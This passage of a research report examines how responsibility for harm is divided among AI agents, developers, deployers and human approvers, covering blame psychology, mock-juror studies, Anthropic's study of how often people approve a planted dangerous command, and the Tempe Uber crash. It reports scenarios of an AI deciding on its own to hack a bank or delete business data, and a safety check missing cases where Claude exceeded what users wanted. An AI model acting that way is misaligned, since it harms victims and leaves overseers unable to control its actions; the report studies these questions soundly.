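An AI agent's share of responsibility can help a reviewer find what needs repair. Here, the first agent's share directs the reviewer to the false statement. The developer has to make the repair if the model tends to guess, or the deployer if it instructed the agent to answer without checking. The size of the share matters little for this purpose, since the reviewer only needs to locate the fault and identify someone who can correct it.

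A share can also be a sum of money that someone else must take over. If the loss is $90,000, the deployer's share is $30,000 and the agents' shares total $60,000. Unless the law made agents legal persons with their own assets, leaving the $60,000 with them would mean the victims go without it. The deployer pays the full $90,000 if it takes over the agents' shares, but only $30,000 if the developer takes them over and pays the $60,000.

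The last result is suspicious, because the developer pays only $45,000 if we group the agents with it before dividing the loss, as in the previous section. Giving the agents their own shares and then transferring those shares to the developer costs it an extra $15,000, and the extra would grow with each necessary agent added. So if people are going to pay for what the agents did, it is better to decide who answers for each agent before dividing the loss among those people and companies.

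## How people assign blame between humans and AI

Jurors, managers and customers judge who was at fault from what they hear happened, without calculating a Shapley value, and their judgments can decide who pays or who loses a job. Psychologists have built models of how people reach these judgments. These models are alternatives to the formal measures for predicting whom people will blame, but an accurate prediction does not show that the blame is fair.

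### Importance before the event

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, started from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which they call pivotality. Pivotality alone can't explain why people blame a lone bystander who ignores an attack more than they blame each member of a group that ignores one. If one helper would have been enough, each member of the group could have stopped the attack alone, so each has a pivotality of 1, like the lone bystander. But the lone bystander mattered more beforehand, because nobody else was there to help. Lagnado and colleagues call how much a party matters beforehand its criticality. In their simplest version, a party has a criticality of 1 if success depends on it, and parties who could replace one another share the 1 equally.

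In one experiment, 40 people online rated how responsible contestants in an imaginary game show were for their team's result. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot enough times, and some teams needed every player to succeed while others needed only one. Ratings rose with a player's pivotality, meaning how close the player's result came to deciding the team's. Under the same team rules, one player's mean rating was 48 out of 100 when two other results would have had to change before that player's mattered, 58 when one would, and 82 or 90 when the player's result was decisive. Ratings also rose with criticality, meaning how much the team needed that player to succeed. In two situations with the same pivotality, the mean was 25 for the less critical player and 66 for the more critical one. A weighted combination of the two measures had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, compared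 with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone.

One comparison contradicts Chockler and Halpern's measure. When all four members of a team failed, people held a player more responsible if the team had needed all four to succeed than if it had needed only one. The measure implies the opposite, because a player could have won the game alone when only one success was needed, but three teammates would also have had to succeed when all four were needed.

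In the handover and approval cases, every step was necessary, so each party scores 1 on both pivotality and criticality, and the model predicts high and roughly equal blame. In the vote case, each reviewer's pivotality is 1/2. The simple rule for criticality doesn't cover a vote that needs two out of three, but Lagnado and colleagues also suggest measuring criticality as the proportion by which the chance of the result falls if the party doesn't contribute. If the other two reviewers are each equally likely to approve or refuse, the chance of release is 3/4 when reviewer 1 approves and 1/4 when it refuses, a fall of two-thirds. The model therefore predicts that people will blame each reviewer less than they blame each party in the handover case. If the other two are known to approve everything, the fall is zero and reviewer 1 seems not to matter.

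The prediction for the vote is probably too low. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *Finding fault* that blame also increases with the number of ways a party could have become decisive. Each reviewer had two, since either colleague could have refused. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues add in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* that people judge a voter by what the vote suggests about the voter's character as well as by what it caused.

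People also blame a party more for performing worse, even when the result is the same. In an earlier game that Lagnado and colleagues describe, players estimated the number of triangles in a figure, and a team lost if anyone was out by more than two. People assigned more blame to a player who was out by four than to one who was out by three. Similarly, an approver who accepts a harmful command within two seconds may attract more blame than one who studies it for two minutes and misses the problem.

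### Blame that shapes the evidence

The formal accounts establish causes first and blame afterwards, but Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, found that people's judgments of blame partly shape their judgments of cause. People more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident when he was speeding to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary present for his parents, even though his reason for speeding couldn't have changed what the car did.

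Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, built a general theory from results like this. People assess three kinds of control: whether someone chose the act freely, how much the act contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the result. But they also react quickly and only half consciously to the people involved. A bad first impression makes them exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the blame they already feel. Alicke calls this blame validation and regards it as a normal part of blaming. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, argue that blame validation can overwhelm people's readiness to forgive.

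On this theory, blame in the approval case depends heavily on details that no causal model would include. The approver contributed to the loss but neither wanted nor foresaw it, which should limit her blame. If observers learn that she was watching football at the time, they will probably treat her approval as more of a cause, even if the screen showed nothing a careful person could have caught. In the handover case, observers may focus on the deployer if it granted the broad access to save money before a bonus round. In the vote case, no reviewer had much effect alone, so blame should be fairly low unless one reviewer comes from a company that people already dislike. The theory doesn't predict the size of these effects.

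### Closeness, norms and intention

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews three more influences on how people choose among the causes in a chain. People tend to choose the act closest to the harm. They also favour acts that broke a norm, and Kevin Reuter and colleagues found in 2014 that this preference nearly cancels the effect of closeness when only the earlier party broke a norm. People also give higher ratings to acts when the actor intended or could foresee the result.

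These influences conflict in the handover case. The second agent was closest to the loss, but the deployer and the first agent did things they shouldn't have done. The second agent also acted on false information, and *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* notes that people usually hold someone less responsible when others forced or manipulated them. In the approval case, the human acted last, so closeness counts against them, as does the norm that an approver should check. In the vote case, all three reviewers did the same thing at the same distance from the harm, so these influences don't distinguish between them unless the log shows whose approval triggered the release.

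### Five studies of a bank hack

Carro and Lagnado tested how people weigh these influences when one of the parties is an AI. In every study, people in the UK and US read a short story online about the theft of millions of dollars from a fictional bank. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the theft would have been without that party. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

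The table gives mean ratings for causality, followed by blame.

| Study and story | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: user asks for money, AI decides to hack | 42 / 45 | 80 / 78 | – |
| 2: user orders the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| 2: user asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| 2: AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | – |
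| 3: AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | – |
| 3: AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | – |
| 4: user orders the hacking, developer ignored its tests | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| 4: AI decides to hack, developer skipped adequate tests | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| 5: user orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 89 / 93 | model 52 / 48, tool 57 / 50 | – |
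| 5: AI decides to hack, AI has two parts | 25 / 28 | model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | – |

The 50 participants in Study 1 considered a scenario in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to break into bank accounts. They rated the AI well above Henry for both causality and blame. This fits all three influences, because the AI acted last, broke the law and chose to do so. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26 per cent concerned intention or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent norm-breaking.

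In Study 2, about 160 people each read one of three stories, which differed in how much the AI decided. When the human, Henry, ordered the hacking, people rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause of the theft, although the AI was closer to it. The but-for test can't explain this gap, because people thought the theft was about as unlikely without Henry as without the AI. Carro and Lagnado point to an earlier experiment with two humans, in which the one who carried out the plan got the higher rating. They suggest that the AI got the lower rating because people saw it as having little freedom to refuse. When the AI chose the means, the ratings were almost the same whether or not it also chose the goal.

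Study 3, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When the AI ordered the hacking and Henry did it, participants again rated Henry as more of a cause and more to blame. The mean blame rating for carrying out an explicit order to hack a bank was therefore 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. The gap was smaller when the hacker had decided to do it, at 94 for the human and 74 for the AI. An investigator can't assume that an AI agent was unable to refuse, since developers train many models to refuse criminal orders. This weakens the argument that humans deserve more blame because they can refuse such orders and understand what the crime means.

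Study 4, which introduced the developer, had 81 people read one story and 78 read another. In one, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer hadn't tested the AI adequately. People rated the developer about the same in both, close to Henry when he ordered the crime and slightly above the AI when he didn't. The developer was the furthest from the theft, so people don't simply blame whoever acted last.

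Carro and Lagnado regard the high ratings for developers as evidence against the responsibility gap. The ratings do show that people look for a responsible human even when an AI made the decision. But philosophers claim that nobody *deserves* blame in certain cases, and a survey can't refute that. This case also wasn't the kind those philosophers have in mind, since the developer had plainly done something wrong.

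Study 5, with 80 people in each condition, divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had only asked for money, his causality rating was 25, compared with 51 in Study 2, where the story treated the AI as a single system. Describing the AI as two parts also lowers the user's Shapley share, but it has to, because Shapley shares add up to a fixed total. The ratings had no fixed total, so people could have rated Henry at 51 again regardless of how they rated each part of the AI.

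Part of the drop probably comes from a change in the story. Henry wanted the money for a political campaign in Study 2, but Studies 4 and 5 left the campaign out. Study 1 had no campaign either, and his causality rating there was 42. With Study 1 as the baseline instead of Study 2, the effect of splitting the AI may be nearer 17 points than 26. The developer's apparent effect on Henry's rating shrinks from 13 points to 4, although Study 4 also had Henry go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his rating. None of these comparisons is a clean experiment, because the groups were recruited at different times. Participants averaged 38 years old in Study 2 and 45 in Study 5.

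How people rank the parties is better supported, because each participant rated all the parties in a story. In Study 5, when the AI decided to hack, participants gave higher causality and blame ratings to the tool that carried out the theft than to the model that planned it. Closeness to the harm therefore seems to matter between two parts of an AI, and people may blame the second agent in the handover case more than the first.

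Even so, stories about bank hacking are a poor guide to accidents. Someone in each story deliberately commits a crime, but nobody in the handover case meant to lose live records. The stories also state who decided what, which investigators often can't establish. No version included a human who approved the last step, or several agents voting. Participants answered alone, within minutes, and nothing depended on their answers, whereas jurors hear both sides and argue with one another before they decide. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that self-reported ratings from two rich countries may not match what people do.

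### Sharing the driving

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) studied innocent mistakes. Fifty people watched 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI took turns driving to the human's workplace and always arrived too late. The human knew which roads were closed, the AI knew where the traffic was heavy, and neither knew about accidents. At one point in each journey, the AI asked whether to switch drivers or carry on, and the human decided.

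The journeys came in pairs. The car took the same route in both, but the maps differed slightly, so the opposite decision would have got the human to work on time in only one of them. The researchers expected people to blame the human more if the opposite decision would have worked and the human could reasonably have been expected to make it. This model predicted the ratings for the human well. The ratings for the AI fit a simpler model, based only on how much the AI had actually contributed to the delay, although the researchers had expected it to matter whether the human would have arrived on time without the AI's help.

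If the same pattern holds in the approval case, people will judge the human by what would have happened had she refused, and the agent by how much damage it did. They might then blame her less if a timer would have approved the command anyway, but blame the agent just as much. This guess is reasonable but uncertain, because driving to work on a small grid is very different from reviewing database commands.

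People who work with an automated system can apparently tell how much they contribute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports a strong correlation between people's sense of their own responsibility and a model's estimate of it, based on the abilities of the person and the system. Observers of an accident, however, may not take into account that a supervisor could contribute little.

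Earlier research on driving produced less consistent results. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2019), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine controlled jointly. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty automated cars. But Matija Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

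Studies continue to disagree. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, a 2025 study by Peidong Mei and colleagues again found that people blamed automated vehicles more than humans, and Joe Brailsford and colleagues found that people gave AI more of the responsibility in everyday tasks. Mengxuan Helen Qiao and colleagues found little difference in a 2025 study of mental health care. There may be no general answer to whether people blame machines more, because some of these studies compare a human and an AI doing the same thing, while others compare two parties with different jobs.

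### Dividing fault as a juror

Courts usually want fault divided into percentages, and they can't assign any to the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans basic training in negligence and asked them to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as an AI deleting business data, and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

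Only 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI any fault in either of their stories. This is hard to compare directly with the blame ratings above 70 in the bank studies, because the jurors divided a fixed total after legal training, while participants in the bank studies rated each party separately. Blaming the AI also depended little on seeing AI as humanlike. The fault that jurors gave it had a correlation of only about 0.1 with how far they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

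The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. The deployer's share fell, although it might have been expected to absorb the AI's. If the law reduces damages by the victim's own share, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $75,000 under the second division. Had the deployer absorbed the AI's share instead, the victim could have recovered $90,000.

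Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. It occurred in 71 of the 97 divisions that had given the AI some fault, assuming the deployer should take over all of that fault. That is a demanding standard, since a juror might instead raise everyone's share in proportion. Even allowing for proportional increases, fault leaked to the victim or user in 26 of 95 divisions. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not rule out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

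The jurors were better at ranking parties than at giving them exact shares of fault. The researchers used a model by Bertram Malle and colleagues to rank the human parties and companies by whether each had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. A higher-ranked party got at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent with randomly shuffled shares. But two parties with the same rank got shares within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of comparisons, against 27 per cent by chance.

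### Whether these judgments should guide allocation

The best reason to take ordinary judgments of blame seriously is that the law already relies on them. Hart and Honoré argued that legal decisions about causation rest on common sense, and in many American cases a jury decides who was at fault and to what degree. People may also be more willing to accept a verdict that matches how they blame each other in daily life. When people assign blame, they consider duties, intentions and how important a safeguard looked beforehand, which the equations leave out. A formal account would be worse if it ignored all of these.

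Blame validation is a reason for caution, though the mock jurors mostly resisted it. In a final stage, Nguyen and colleagues taught some of them rules under which a small change in fault causes a large change in what someone pays. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 divisions of fault crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned rules without a threshold. But one juror, whose rule could make a deployer pay everything at 51 per cent, raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51. The juror justified this by assuming that the deployer had given the user reason to think the data would be safe. That was not in the story, and the juror seems to have found the reason after making the decision.

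The more serious objection is that people's judgments seem to change when a story splits the AI into a model and a tool, even though the facts are the same. A user's lawyer could exploit this by describing the software as many components. A court could guard against it by having jurors consider both descriptions before they decide, since few people would knowingly defend giving Henry a lower rating merely because the AI was described as two parts instead of one.

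It is harder to decide whether it should matter that a party is human. If AI agents can't deserve blame, people are right to blame a human more than an AI for the same act. But the blame they withhold from the agent shouldn't fall on the victim, or on whichever human was nearest. The juror who moved the AI's 15 per cent away from the deployer had no evident reason to think the victim had been more careless than before.

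Jurors can reasonably decide whether a deployer should have restricted a password, and whether granting broad access was a worse failing than approving a command without reading it. The exact percentages of responsibility they assign deserve less trust, especially when an AI is among the parties. Before asking for percentages, a judge could tell jurors which company answers for each agent, so that they don't have to reassign an agent's share themselves.

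## Humans who approve by habit, and oversight roles that can bear responsibility

To compare an unread approval with a careless grant of access, a juror needs to know whether reading the command would have prevented the harm. The causal measures don't show this, because they treat the human who approved the command as a full but-for cause whether the command was plainly destructive or looked exactly like the four hundred before it.

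### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on this question. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text differed, so approving it did no damage.

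Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). About 17 per cent of testers who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who met it after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

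Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The testers had no records of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding a live database might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people and is less certain than the overall rate. If hasty testers got through more prompts, their haste, rather than fatigue, explains some of the fall.

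A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false alarms on 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from its employees' work. Its figure for misses is less favourable, as the check let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of these misses, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which was the employee's job in the dental example.

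The number and kind of decisions also seem to matter. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe, and users may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. But the rejections do show that people will refuse an agent's proposal when the question is worth their attention. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also tried to avoid prompts by writing a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules covered almost any command.

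Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those that used the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### What the approver and the deployer could have changed

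Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness multiplies the rise in the chance of harm by a factor that shrinks as the better option becomes more burdensome. If a dangerous command reaches the approver and she approves it by habit, the study's figures give a 0.864 chance that the harm goes through. Nobody has measured how well she would do if she read every command carefully. If careful reading still left a 0.20 chance of harm, approving by habit would raise that chance by 0.664.

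If reading the commands had a cost of 0, her blameworthiness would be 0.664. But if reading every command properly had a cost of 75 on a scale where N is 100, because she couldn't do the rest of her job, her blameworthiness would fall to 0.664 × 25/100, or 0.166. She could also reduce the chance of harm to zero by refusing every command. If refusing had a cost of 95, because she would soon be out of work, that option would give only 0.043. The formula uses the highest figure, so her blameworthiness would stay at 0.166.

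The deployer chose human prompts when it could have used the automated check. The chance of harm was 0.864 with human prompts and would have been 0.11 with the check, so the deployer's choice raised it by 0.754. Anthropic no longer charges users on its individual and team plans for running the check, so little needs to be discounted for cost.

| Whose choice | Better option | Fall in chance of harm | Cost out of 100 | Blameworthiness |
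|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Read every command, at no cost | 0.664 | 0 | 0.664 |
| Approver | Read all 400 commands | 0.664 | 75 | 0.166 |
| Approver | Read all 20 commands, if the deployer sends only 20 | 0.664 | 3.75 | 0.639 |
| Approver | Read commands on a screen that shows nothing useful | 0 | any | 0 |
| Deployer | Use the automated check | 0.754 | 0 | 0.754 |

The approver's and deployer's figures are nearly equal when the cost of reading is zero, but the deployer's is four and a half times hers when the cost is 75. So the result depends mostly on this cost, which the deployer largely controls because it decides how many commands need approval. The third row assumes that the cost of reading is proportional to the number of commands. Cutting the queue from 400 commands to 20 makes the job fairer, and makes an approver much more blameworthy if she still doesn't read them. A deployer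 that keeps the queue long can't reasonably complain that the approver should have read everything.

These figures apply once a dangerous command has arrived. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, the fall in risk per command is a thousand times smaller for both, which doesn't change who could have reduced the risk more. The deployer's figure also depends on what the deployer should have known. Using the 17 per cent miss rate from real cases instead of 11 per cent lowers that figure to 0.694. A deployer that set up its prompts before anyone published such figures had less reason to expect a 13.6 per cent catch rate, although automation researchers had warned about inattentive supervisors for decades.

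### How much of the outcome the human determines

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take a different approach. They ask how much of the variation in what a system does comes from the human and not from the automation. Let Z be the action that the system finally carries out, and let Y stand for everything the automation observed, concluded and recommended. The human's share is

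Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the automation did. The human's share is 0 if she always follows the automation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to the automation's.

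Suppose an automated check flags 20 per cent of commands as dangerous. The human refuses 90 per cent of the flagged commands and 5 per cent of the others, so she refuses 22 per cent overall. The entropy of her decision, H(Z), is then 0.76 bits. Given the check's result, 0.32 bits remain, so her share of responsibility is 0.32/0.76, or about 0.42.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that identifies targets and needs a human's involvement to fire. They assume a rational operator who has some information of her own and knows how reliable the machine is. In their example, her share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. If the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when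 both are poor, because she can't rely much on a poor machine. A human who must authorise each shot has the same share as one who can only veto it, if we ignore the time each has to react.

Keeping a human in the loop therefore doesn't ensure that the human has much influence. Douer and Meyer warn that calling someone with little influence responsible can expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame. People can also make the opposite mistake to habitual approval. In Douer and Meyer's later experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, participants who were bad at a classification task relied too little on a system that was better at it, and so took on a larger share of the responsibility than they should have.

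The measure works poorly in the approval case. If the human approves everything, Z never varies, and the formula divides zero by zero. If she decides by tossing a coin, her share is 1, because the automation explains none of her decisions. Douer and Meyer's assumption of a rational operator rules out such behaviour in theory, but an investigator who calculates the share from real logs would count random clicks as a contribution. The measure also assumes stable behaviour, so it doesn't fit approvers who become less attentive during a session. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles.

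A more basic problem is that entropy depends on how often outcomes occur and ignores how much they matter. Suppose the check flags 10 per cent of commands, and the human always refuses those. She also refuses one in a thousand of the commands the check passes, each of which would have destroyed a database. Her share is about 2 per cent, although she is the only reason the databases survive. A low share shows only that a person rarely changes the outcome, so her role may still matter and she may still be to blame for neglecting it.

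### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions doesn't show how to judge a single one. The Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use this case to ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that turns out to be right, given how many turn out to be wrong.

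They propose two measures for a single event. One compares the probabilities a rational person would reach using all the evidence with those they would reach from the system's evidence alone and from their own alone. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger that person's share in forming it. The other measure is how reasonable the action was:

reasonableness = e^U(action taken) / e^U(best action)

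U is the expected benefit, given everything the person knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and much worse actions score close to 0.

In their example, a system warns of a fault that is present 20 per cent of the time. The warning alone puts the probability of a fault at 72 per cent, the operator's own observation alone puts it at 1 per cent, and the two combined put it at 8 per cent. The operator rejects the warning, and there is a fault. The operator's share in forming the estimate is 79 per cent, and the decision scores 1 for reasonableness because rejecting the warning had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it. The operator therefore contributed most of the information behind a damaging mistake but made the right decision on the evidence.

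This distinction is useful to an incident reviewer, but the scores depend on the units used to record benefits, because the formula uses exponentials. Douer and Meyer give a close case in which the worse option scores 78 per cent. Recording the same benefits in units a tenth the size would lower that score to about 9 per cent. The measure reliably identifies the best action, but it isn't a good scale of how bad the others were.

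The measure also takes the person's information as given. An approver who never opened the log knew only that the last four hundred commands were harmless. With only that information, approving the next one was probably reasonable. In habitual approval, the decision not to look is usually the one that matters, but the measure excuses her unless "open the log first" is on the list of actions she could have taken.

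### The Tempe crash

The fatal Uber crash mentioned at the start of the report shows how hard it can be to judge that decision. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

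The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The design relied on the human operator to take over.

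The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had removed several other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched these off while its system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on, varying Herzberg's movements and assuming ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per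 car to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Either an attentive operator or Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the death, so the lack of each was probably a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The NTSB nevertheless called the operator's failure to monitor the road the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failures as contributing, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The causal facts don't require that ranking, but it matches the ordinary tendency, described in the previous section, to pick the act that is closest to the harm and breaks a clear rule.

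The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors, who do assign fault, charged only the operator. She was originally charged with negligent homicide and received three years of supervised probation for endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Crumple zones and culpable approvers

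Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography). The concept is close to Porter and colleagues' liability sink, but it covers blame and reputation as well as legal liability. A newspaper column, reposted as Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the Uber operator, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France flight.

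The Uber operator only partly fits the description. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, three weeks of training and a clear view of the road, and she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Company policy banned phones. Her case is the best evidence that blaming the nearest human isn't always scapegoating, since some approvers and operators had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm and didn't use them. Putting the phone away would have required almost no sacrifice, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula hardly reduces her blame.

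Uber's operators were supposed to watch the road throughout, with their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, rather than wait for a handover. This would answer Porter and colleagues if they objected that two to four seconds is far less than the ten they consider the minimum for taking over an autonomous vehicle safely.

The NTSB also concluded that her distraction was a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so their supervision gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. This explains why an operator might feel safe watching a show, but it doesn't make doing so reasonable. The tendency counts more against Uber, which could have found it described in decades of research and had cameras that would have revealed it. Her culpability doesn't reduce Uber's,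 since blameworthiness isn't a fixed amount to divide. She could fairly be blamed, but it was unfair that she alone was prosecuted.

One way to tell a culpable approver from a crumple zone is to compare them with others in the same job. In Anthropic's study, 86 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command. When nearly everyone fails, the fault probably lies in the task, and who gets blamed is mostly a matter of who happened to be on duty when the bad command came. If 95 per cent of people had caught it, the failure would reflect much more on the individual. Uber had little evidence on whether the Tempe operator was unusual, because supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

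### Laws that require a human

Governments often rely on human oversight roles to make automated decisions acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that a human keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

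Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each decision. Discretion does little good if people use it badly, and the evidence suggests that they often do. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations, based on risk scores, to release a defendant, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The policies don't define meaningful involvement, and the usual ways to achieve it work poorly. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and people keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

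One reason to expect this is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it makes better predictions than its staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that human oversight lets agencies and vendors praise an algorithm as better than human judgment and then, when it does harm, blame the human who was supposed to catch the error. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives weren't blameless, since they could have investigated properly, but the department's leaders chose to use a system that was nearly always wrong.

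Most of this evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can look up the answer. An approver of database commands is sometimes better placed, because someone can check whether a database is live. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So the conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, but Green's proposal doesn't depend on it. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. An agency whose staff can catch errors should be able to provide that evidence.

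### What a role needs before blame can attach

Under the formula for blameworthiness, an approver can be to blame for not taking care only if care would have lowered the chance of harm without placing an unfair burden on her. This suggests the evidence should cover both how much care would have helped and how much of a burden it would have been.

An approver's care lowers the chance of harm only if she can tell a bad command from a good one and stop it. To tell them apart, she needs information beyond the assurance of the agent that proposed the command, and the skill to interpret it. She also needs the power to reject the command in practice as well as formally. Douer and Meyer describe bank employees who review fraud alerts and worry that a wrong decision will damage their standing with their supervisors. An approver who is reprimanded for every delay isn't free to reject commands, even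 if she has a "reject" button.

How hard it is for an approver to review carefully depends on how much time she has for each decision and how many decisions she has to make. Even with a minute for each command, she may stop concentrating by the fiftieth.

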